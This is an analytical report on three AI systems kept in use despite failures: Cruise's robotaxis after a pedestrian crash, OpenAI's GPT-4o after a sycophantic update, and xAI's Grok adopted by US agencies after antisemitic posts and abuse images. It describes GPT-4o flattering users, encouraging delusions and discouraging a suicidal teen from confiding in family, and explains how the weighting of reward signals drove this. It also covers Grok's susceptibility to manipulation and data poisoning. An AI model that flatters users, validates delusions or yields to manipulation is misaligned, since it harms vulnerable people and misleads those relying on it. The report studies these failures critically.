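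Cruise kept working on the technology after the suspension. It restarted supervised driving on May 14, 2024, and that August it recalled the older software in 1,194 cars, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). GM was still paying for the work, and EVMagz ran a headline about another $850 million for resumed tests. Cruise had not returned to driverless service when GM ended the project.

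### Why GM gave up on robotaxis

GM announced its decision on December 10, 2024, citing the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market (GM, 2024). The announcement does not mention the crash. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* gives more weight to red tape and the crash, which had slowed Cruise's development, and adds that the company had never made money.

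Safety alone does not explain the timing, since Cruise had a software fix within a month and GM kept funding it for another year. But the fix covered only what the car did after a collision. Koopman also found that the software had sped up toward a person in a crosswalk and lost track of a person another car had just hit. Fixing faults like these and regaining regulators' trust would have taken time and money, so safety problems could easily have shown up in GM's accounts as costs.

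Cost alone doesn't explain GM's exit from robotaxis either. Cruise was already losing money in June 2023, when GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, repeated a forecast that it could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The suspension then delayed that revenue while rivals such as Waymo kept carrying passengers. Most likely, losing permission to operate made an expensive bet much worse, and cost and competition then led GM to leave. GM had a reason to emphasize cost and competition, because they made the exit look like financial discipline, but a saving of more than $1 billion a year is large enough to be a real motive.

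The case counts against a strong version of the sunk-cost explanation. GM had spent far more than most owners of flawed AI systems will, and it still quit, whereas most of the students Arkes and Blumer asked about an outclassed plane chose to finish it. Guenzel found that the effect of past costs weakened after the executive who had made the deal left. Barra was chief executive both when GM bought Cruise in 2016 and when it gave the business up, so escalation of commitment should also have been strong.

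Past spending may still have delayed GM's decision to stop the taxis. GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year after the crash, which could have been escalation or a reasonable bet that Cruise could repair its cars and win back its permits. The public record does not show which it was. GM also had another use for Cruise's engineers, so it could stop the taxis without having to call the whole investment a waste.

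### What GM reused and what it built

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that no version of Cruise's driving system was operating on public roads. The system had therefore been retired from its original role.

GM's clearest reuse was of Cruise's technical team, which it said it would combine with its own. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* described a plan to apply Cruise's expertise to personal vehicles. It is less clear how much of Cruise's software and driving data went with the staff, because GM's announcement listed neither. This affects the risk because reused code for predicting pedestrians' movements could carry over a fatal weakness that engineers who had studied it might avoid in a new design.

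GM has sold Super Cruise, the product they joined, since 2017. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads as long as they keep watching the road. Despite its name, it did not come from Cruise's robotaxis. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that it was available on more than 20 models by October 2026. GM plans to launch a version in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV, that will let drivers look away from the road to read or watch a film.

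Much of the equipment for that version is new. Feder (2026) reported in *GM Just Laid Out Its Entire Future* that the 2028 Escalade IQ will be the first model with GM's new electrical system, which runs the car from a central computer. At the same event, GM promoted its decades of data as an advantage in designing and testing vehicles, so this is not evidence that it reused Cruise's driving records.

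In October 2026, GM said it would extend eyes-off driving to its large pickups and SUVs, which Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) called its best-selling and most profitable vehicles. EconoTimes (2026) reported that GM had begun track tests but had not set a date for these models.

### Risk and liability in private cars

With Super Cruise, a person at the wheel can notice a bump and brake. The system is also meant mainly for highways, where pedestrians are much rarer than on city streets. Both changes reduce the chance of another crash like the one in San Francisco.

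The driver is a weaker safeguard once GM allows them to look away from the road. At 65 miles an hour a car covers about 95 feet every second, and a driver watching a film needs time to understand what is happening. GM is studying this in a simulator, where volunteers play the phone game Candy Crush until the car alerts them to take over. In San Francisco, the Cruise robotaxi stopped for only a twentieth of a second before it began to pull over. A distracted driver could not have prevented that, but might have cut short the seven seconds that followed.

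However, a rare flaw can cause collisions regularly in a mass-market product, because so many vehicles use it. In December 2024, drivers were using Super Cruise for more than 10 million miles a month. If Super Cruise had the fault that Cruise recalled, at the rate Cruise estimated, that much driving would produce between one and twelve serious collisions a year. This is only an illustration, since Cruise had fixed the fault and highway driving is different. Super Cruise would also be harder to withdraw, because GM would have to switch off a feature that customers had paid for in their own cars, whereas Cruise or GM owned every robotaxi and could ground the fleet in a day.

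GM is also probably liable for a smaller share of the harm with Super Cruise than it was with robotaxis. A robotaxi had no driver, so only the company could answer for the car's part in a crash. Super Cruise drivers have to watch the road, so GM can argue that a driver who failed to step in was at fault, although an injured person may still sue GM over a defective product. GM's argument about inattentive drivers becomes much weaker when it tells them they may look away. American courts have had little chance to decide who should pay in that case, because no passenger car now in production has an eyes-off system.

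### Salvage or evasion?

Moving the technology would be evasion if GM had kept using the same flawed system in a place with fewer rules and someone else to blame. There is some reason to suspect that it did. The industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid told St. John and Householder that there is little real regulation of driver assistance systems, and that carmakers are seeking approval for eyes-off driving state by state. NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, but it closed the case because of the recall and because the cars were no longer on the road, without finding that they had been careful enough.

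But GM still faces some oversight. Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA even when the car has only driver assistance, and the agency's 2024 settlement with Cruise also binds its parent companies and successors. So far this looks much more like salvage, because the taxis stopped running and the current product requires a driver to watch the road.

GM will face a harder test as it removes the driver's role step by step. *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026) reports that GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, expects self-driving in private cars to converge with robotaxis. GM also hopes its cars will one day run errands with nobody inside, according to *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You* (Chilton, 2026). Such cars would return to the driverless role that Cruise's cars lost in 2023. Before then, GM could show regulators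 which Cruise software it has reused and how the new system responds when another car knocks a pedestrian into its path.

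## GPT-4o's rollback, return and retirement

A regulator stopped Cruise's robotaxis by suspending their permits, but no regulator decided whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4o stayed in use, and the loudest outside pressure came from customers who wanted to keep it. OpenAI put GPT-4o into its chatbot ChatGPT in May 2024. It later rolled back one version because it flattered users, removed the model, restored it within days, restricted it and then withdrew it from ChatGPT. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days from release to withdrawal, 451 of them as ChatGPT's default model.

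### How an update taught GPT-4o to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update of April 25, 2025 led GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. With only two signals, the total reward would be

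R = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂

where r₁ is the score from the main signal, r₂ is the score for user approval, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the main signal still prefers honesty.

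The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Most of the tests before launch looked good. The model generally did well on fixed sets of questions about math, coding and conversation, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said that users of the new version, known inside the company as HH, were more likely to come back every day. No test before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models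 already warned against it, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025).

The warnings came from staff who talked with the model. OpenAI said some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If they are right, people at OpenAI had identified the flaw before the launch.

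According to both accounts, OpenAI trusted the numbers over its testers, which it later called "the wrong call." The A/B test was a poor check on this flaw because it measured how much users liked the answers, which is what the training had rewarded.

The rollback was fast. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday complaints had convinced it that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI still had that version and ran the model on computers it controlled, whereas Michigan had no substitute ready for MiDAS.

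### A rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. The rollback therefore redeployed a version that OpenAI knew had a milder form of the same flaw.

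Nobody has published a measurement of how much milder it was, but several later tests compared GPT-4o with its replacement, GPT-5, and show how much sycophancy remained. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for both models, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test in the ordinary ChatGPT interface.

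| Tester | Measure | GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Sycophancy score on fixed conversations | 64% lower (0.052 against 0.145) |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Sycophancy in real conversations | 69% less common for free users, 75% for paying users |
| Clinicians working with OpenAI, October 2025 | Undesired answers in difficult mental health conversations | 39–52% fewer |
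| Kirgis and colleagues | Harmful behaviors per reply, weighted by strength | About two-thirds fewer |

The first result is the weakest, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score. The independent test is small but more convincing. Kirgis and colleagues had another language model play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas in 14 scenarios. Two research assistants graded each of the chatbot's 20 replies for behaviors such as treating a delusion as true. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o but was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user.

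Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. Raine's conversations began before OpenAI released HH, the version it later withdrew, so the danger was not confined to that version. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because hundreds of millions of people used it and some would have become ill anyway.

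### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Existing GPT-4o conversations now opened in GPT-5. The next day, Altman announced on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (Willison, 2025). By August 12, every paying customer had GPT-4o by default, and OpenAI had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users got only GPT-5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*.

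Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the reversal to customers leaving. In its 2026 announcement of the model's retirement, OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work, such as developing creative ideas, off the model and preferred its conversational style and warmth. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the "level of attachment" had surprised him and that failing to keep the model for a while "was a miss" (Heath, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

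Some protesters were emotionally attached to GPT-4o or relied on it for work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days. About 27 percent expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person had used it as a "partner in my creative business" and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others said it had helped them through anxiety or depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) cites a Japanese user who described crying all morning.

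These posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot show what most users thought. But some people who weren't activists also preferred GPT-4o. When Surge AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers, asked evaluators to compare the two models, 48 percent preferred GPT-4o and 43 percent preferred GPT-5. Users could also have a fair complaint without believing the model was a person. They had learned how it responded and built routines around it, and paying customers had chosen it from a menu that OpenAI then removed.

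Altman said that users' attachment to GPT-4o made him uneasy, and suggested that some of them wanted a "yes man." Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* criticizes such remarks for treating ordinary grief as an illness. The criticism is partly right, because many users valued the model for reasons unrelated to delusion. But the warmth they missed was hard to separate from the flaw, since a model that agrees readily and never seems to judge can encourage a delusional person as well as comfort a lonely one.

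### Why the protest worked

GPT-4o's users noticed immediately when they lost access to it. They could say what had changed, find each other through a hashtag and cancel their subscriptions, and OpenAI could count the cancellations.

People the model may have harmed were scattered and much harder to identify. Someone whose delusion a chatbot encourages will often think the conversation is going well, and may even press thumbs-up. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later described these emails as an early sign of a problem. The people who sent them would have looked like satisfied customers in the company's usage figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress at the time.

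When OpenAI did look, it estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, those shares equal 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates cover all of ChatGPT after GPT-5 had become the default. They do not show that a model caused anyone's symptoms.

OpenAI compares finding such users to screening for a rare disease. Of a million users, 700 would have signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else (both rates are invented for illustration), it would flag 630 people with these signs and 9,993 without them. Only about 6 percent of its alerts would be correct. The sepsis model produced mostly false alarms for the same reason.

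The model may also have harmed some of the people who loved it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That could mean heavy use is harmful, or that unhappy people use chatbots more.

The value of keeping the system, V in the decision rule, included subscriptions that OpenAI could lose within days. Most of the harm would fall on users and their families, and OpenAI would pay for it only if a court later ordered it to. Missing information cannot explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o, because the company had published the model's sycophancy score on the day it removed the model. Sunk cost is also a weak explanation, since OpenAI had willingly replaced GPT-4o and restored it only when customers objected.

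Commercial pressure continued after OpenAI restored GPT-4o. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

By late September, OpenAI had started testing a system that switched sensitive or emotional conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a model that reasons at greater length, whatever the user had chosen. People could still use GPT-4o for fiction or brainstorming, but not for the conversations where it was most dangerous, if the system recognized them. Many users resented the switching. Wu, who collected #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, found that about 8 percent of the interpretable posts were mainly about such interventions.

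The restriction came about seven weeks after Altman agreed to restore the model. OpenAI could have announced an end date months ahead and had the switching system ready before removing or restoring any model. That would have given users time to adjust and protected at least some vulnerable people. Restoring GPT-4o was a reasonable response to its abrupt removal, but doing so before adding the safeguard favored the users who complained over vulnerable users who could not.

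### Withdrawal from ChatGPT in 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more warmth, better support for creative work and a choice of personalities. OpenAI did not mention lawsuits or harm to users in the announcement. It retired several other models on the same day, which makes the decision look more like a routine removal of models than a response to the flaw.

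The figure of 0.1 percent makes the remaining demand look smaller than it was. It would mean 800,000 people if applied to 800 million weekly users, although the number of daily users was presumably lower. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so if one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could. Many days' counts would also omit people who used the model only once or twice a week.

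Protest on X peaked around the withdrawal. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts over eight months, an average of about ten posts per account. Of the posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28 percent argued that no alternative was equivalent. These percentages are approximate because Wu used a smaller OpenAI model to sort the posts.

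OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time, although the online protest was larger than in August. Most customers had moved to newer models by then, so those who remained could threaten much less of its income. The company had also given notice and time to try the alternatives, but the notice was only 15 days. People who had arranged their work or emotional lives around GPT-4o could fairly say that this was not the "plenty" of notice Altman had promised. Lai suggests gentler ways to end such a service, including keeping the old model as an option or letting users carry parts of the relationship over to a new one.

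Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's help page on the retirement. Developers could also still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build a model into their own products. On February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that followed ChatGPT's updates, but Wu found in August 2026 that a fixed version from November 2024 was still available. By this report's definition, GPT-4o had therefore not been retired, because OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT but still offered it through the API.

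Kirgis and colleagues also tested the API version of GPT-4o that tracked ChatGPT's updates. Its replies contained nearly twice as much harmful behavior as GPT-4o's replies in the chat interface, and it referred people to outside help far less often. They did not test the November 2024 version, which may behave better because it predates the updates that Altman called too sycophantic.

### The lawsuits

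Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, two weeks after the company restored GPT-4o to all paying customers. On November 6 two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to an Associated Press story summarized by the Japanese website Remember Who Did What.

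OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. It had already admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In its answer to the Raine suit that November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had violated its terms by misusing the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Causation will probably be the hardest thing for the families to prove, since a court has to decide what would have happened to one person without the chatbot. OpenAI's own measurements may help them argue that a safer design was possible. In a post after the first suit, the company reported that GPT-5 gave poor answers in mental health emergencies over 25 percent less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI can also present this as evidence that it fixed the problem. Anyone harmed by GPT-4o after its return could respond that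 OpenAI already had the safer model when it brought GPT-4o back.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law filed three of the private suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). In another, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication of their daughter, who had epilepsy and later died (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). These suits concern ChatGPT more broadly, and not all of them are claims about GPT-4o. The Raine case and the seven suits from November 2025 were still pending in October 2026.

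If the plaintiffs win large damages, OpenAI will bear a bigger share of the harm than it could have expected when it restored the model. The withdrawal also made the allegations harder for outsiders to test. Independent experts can run the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not released a snapshot of the model as it behaved in 2025. They would need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to examine the later versions that many of these people used.

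## Grok's move into the US government

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for customers who already relied on it. The US government, by contrast, became a new customer for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, while Grok's failures were making news around the world. Grok also answers people on X, Musk's social network, where its most notorious failure happened.

### The posts of July 2025

xAI updated Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025. Over the next 16 hours its replies on X praised Hitler and repeated slurs about Jews. It called itself "MechaHitler," the name of a robot Hitler in a 1992 video game, as The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract* recounts. xAI paused the replies on the evening of July 8, removed the offensive posts and apologized.

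xAI said the update had accidentally restored old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted posts on X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company then deleted the old code, reorganized the system and published Grok's new system prompt.

That account fits a failure that began with an update. But on July 12, in a post quoted by Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." A foundation model is also called a base model. If Musk was right, new instructions could suppress the tendency without removing it.

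xAI soon had to change the instructions again. Grok 4, which it released on July 9, searched the web when people asked for its surname and found the MechaHitler joke. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought. Willison (2025) describes the new prompt, which told Grok to rely on its own analysis. There had also been an earlier incident. In May, Grok had denied the Holocaust and repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI blamed that on an unauthorized change to the system prompt.

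### When did the Pentagon choose xAI?

On July 14, six days after xAI paused the replies, the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said the contracts would help the department use AI agents in areas from combat to office work. Its announcement did not mention the posts.

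| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Grok denies the Holocaust on X |
| June 4 | The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, meets xAI |
| June 17 | The Defense Department awards OpenAI the first of its four contracts |
| June 26 | Date on xAI service terms marked as approved by GSA |
| July 7–8 | Grok praises Hitler on X |
| July 14 | The Defense Department announces xAI's contract |

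Officials had probably chosen Grok before the posts appeared, although the dates make it look as though they chose it afterward. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* cites reports that the Pentagon had not considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025) quotes a former Pentagon contracting official who said xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. The talks therefore most likely took place between March and early July. Outsiders cannot date them more exactly because the department had posted no contracting records by September, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned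 xAI*.

After the July posts, the department did not stop or delay a purchase already under way, but that does not show that it went looking for a supplier with a bad record. The May incident matters more for judging what the buyers knew, because it probably happened while they were still considering xAI.

### GSA drops Grok and takes it back

GSA hesitated. Its leaders had been so eager after the June meeting that staff kept asking whether they were sure. The week after the July posts, managers asked how the Grok deal was going. One employee told Wired that the staff's reaction was "Do you not read a newspaper?", according to The Independent's summary of Wired's reporting.

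In early August, GSA announced partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not with xAI. The reseller Carahsoft also removed xAI from its federal offerings. Two people told Wired that the posts had ended the deal. GSA did not confirm this, and said a model's absence was not "a final determination," according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*.

Later that month a senior GSA official told colleagues by email to put Grok back on the purchasing list "ASAP per the WH [White House]." Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* reports that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on sale to agencies by Friday, August 29. On September 25 GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could use Grok for 42 cents until March 2027 and that xAI engineers would help set it up.

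### The images of January 2026

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Soon afterward, the Pentagon agreed to add Grok in early 2026.

Before that happened, people used Grok to fill X with sexualized images of real people, including children. A March 15 letter from Senator Warren (2026) cites researchers' estimate that Grok made over three million sexual images, of which over 23,000 showed children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation, as Briefly's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* reports. Several American state attorneys general also investigated. xAI kept image generation and editing available but limited them to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could misuse them.

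On January 12, the day the British regulator announced its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that Grok would go live on Pentagon networks later that month. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reports that he dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars" and promised the Pentagon's AI would "not be woke." The purchase came before this scandal, so officials were again deciding whether to stop, this time with months of reporting about Grok available.

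### From office work to air strikes

In late February, xAI reached a deal to put Grok on classified systems. On May 1, the department announced wider agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had bought xAI. The department disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed all "lawful operational use," as Warren (2026) complained in a July 6 letter.

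One account of how the US military has used Grok comes from a lawsuit over pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges that an xAI data center near Memphis is illegally polluting the air, and the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss the case. In a sworn statement supporting that request, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wrote that Grok had "enabled" American forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Stanley also listed military planning, logistics, personnel management and medical supplies among Grok's uses (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*).

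This is strong evidence that the military used Grok in the war, but weaker evidence of how much Grok contributed. Stanley was arguing that the data center was vital, which gave him a reason to stress the benefits. He described faster operations, but it is unclear from the published extracts whether Grok suggested targets, checked them or summarized reports for the people doing that work, and the extracts include no error rate.

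Grok reached GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, seven months after Hegseth's target. ChatGPT arrived the same day, so the delay was probably not a penalty for Grok's behavior. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, suggested using Grok for market research and managing supplies, and announced no special limits in response to the earlier incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* that, with the two additions, the platform offered three companies' models to a workforce of more than 3 million. About 1.7 million people had used the platform by then, but nearly all of that use came before Grok was added.

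Reviewers have warned of problems with the government version of Grok, but no accidents in its use are publicly known. Accidents on classified networks would probably stay secret, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that it is safe.

### Why a new customer would accept the risk

Sunk cost can't explain the first purchase, because the government had not yet paid for Grok. It also can't explain why police departments hire officers fired elsewhere. Once the military had built Grok into its planning, replacing it would have cost more, and Stanley's statement shows that officials treated it as hard to do without. This replacement cost, R in the decision rule, is a legitimate reason to keep a system but not to buy it.

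The government says it adopted Grok because it wants several suppliers. The Defense Department says this prevents "vendor lock," in which a customer cannot easily leave one company. Fortune (2025) reports that a GSA official told the Wall Street Journal the agency liked "strong competition and market tension" between AI companies. The argument is sound, but a fourth supplier adds less than a second, and in July 2025 the Defense Department was signing with three of xAI's rivals on the same terms. V, the value of the system, should therefore include only what Grok added beyond the rivals' systems.

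That value rose in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, the military's preferred model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products, which a federal judge ruled illegal in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok for any lawful purpose. Google's and OpenAI's models were then approved only for unclassified work, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, so refusing Grok as well would have left the military with few options on classified networks. By May the military had agreements with several other companies, so a shortage of alternatives was a weaker excuse for using Grok.

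xAI's willingness to accept any lawful use explains the government's choice of the company better than price does. Grok cost each civilian agency 42 cents, while OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1, Google charged 47 cents and Meta charged nothing. Prices this low make it easy for agencies to try every model, but they aren't a reason to prefer Grok. They are also a poor guide to later costs, since GSA's agreement with xAI offers agencies an upgrade to larger subscriptions.

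Political influence may also have mattered. The email about the White House is direct evidence of it at GSA, but the evidence at the Pentagon is circumstantial. xAI entered the competition while Musk was a White House adviser, and he had publicly fallen out with President Trump by the time the department announced the contract. The quarrel makes a simple favor less likely, though the department could have made its decision before then.

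### Is the government version a different product?

The best defense of the purchase is that a chatbot's behavior on X is weak evidence of how a version set up for government staff would behave. The department did not make this argument in its announcements, but it would justify buying a model with a bad public record. A government version can have its own system prompt, no image generator and no strangers trying to provoke it. If xAI was right to blame the old instructions for the July failure, the cause was how the bot on X was set up, not the underlying model.

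This argument is most convincing for the images, because an agency can leave out the tool that makes them. It is weaker for the July posts, because Musk blamed the underlying model, which the government version would share. The Department of War also promised staff "real-time global insights from the X platform" when it first announced its plan for Grok in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Grok 4 had picked up the MechaHitler joke through a web search, so connecting the government version to X could bring back some of the same risk.

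The defense fails for government reviewers' warnings about Grok. People who had examined it told the Wall Street Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model depends on. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects military communications, found security concerns that other models did not have. GSA officials called Grok overly compliant and easy to manipulate, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. Musk had also called it "too compliant to user prompts" in July 2025. For an army, this flaw is more dangerous than offensive jokes, because an enemy who can plant false information in the material Grok reads might change a summary that an officer relies on.

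### Objections and replies

In September 2025 Warren asked the Pentagon what work xAI would do, who would be accountable for failures, and whether Musk had discussed the contract while working for the government. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the department replies to members of Congress directly, and xAI did not respond.

On February 9, 2026, six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the department had reviewed Grok's antisemitic posts and fake pornography before his January speech, and whether xAI or SpaceX could see what military staff typed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). In March, Warren asked what the department had done about the NSA's and GSA's concerns. By July she was still complaining about its "continued refusal" to answer questions from Congress or the public about its AI contracts.

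The advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) asked the White House budget office to withdraw Grok from all agencies. It argued that Grok broke the administration's own rules on safety and neutrality, and cited testimony by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who acknowledged that the reported behavior contradicted an executive order. More than 30 organizations signed a similar letter in February 2026. An essay in Notice & Comment, a law blog, argued that the government was obliged to suspend Grok until a safety review was complete.

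GSA gave the fullest reply. In August 2025, it said that it applied the same checks to every company and that every evaluation followed "rigorous safety protocols." That is hard to accept as a full account of how Grok got back on the list, given the White House email sent within weeks. The Defense Department has mostly answered by describing AI's benefits and how many people use it.

### Would a test have stopped the purchase?

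Lost information explains very little here. GSA's managers may have missed the July posts for a few days, but their staff told them. At the Pentagon, according to the Journal, the head of responsible AI circulated memos about Grok's safety problems and then stepped down, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Still, officials who knew about the scandals may not have known p, the chance of harm in the jobs they had in mind, which they could have learned only by testing.

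No test in June 2025 could have caught the July failure directly, because xAI had not yet released the update that caused it. A buyer would have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model or its instructions. Even then, rare failures are hard to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability q each time, the chance that n independent test questions reveal at least one is

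1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the failure rate q were 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions would have about a 10 percent chance of finding the problem, and a tester would need about 30,000 questions for a 95 percent chance. Pentagon staff entered tens of millions of prompts into GenAI.mil in its first five months. At the same hypothetical rate, 10 million prompts would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers.

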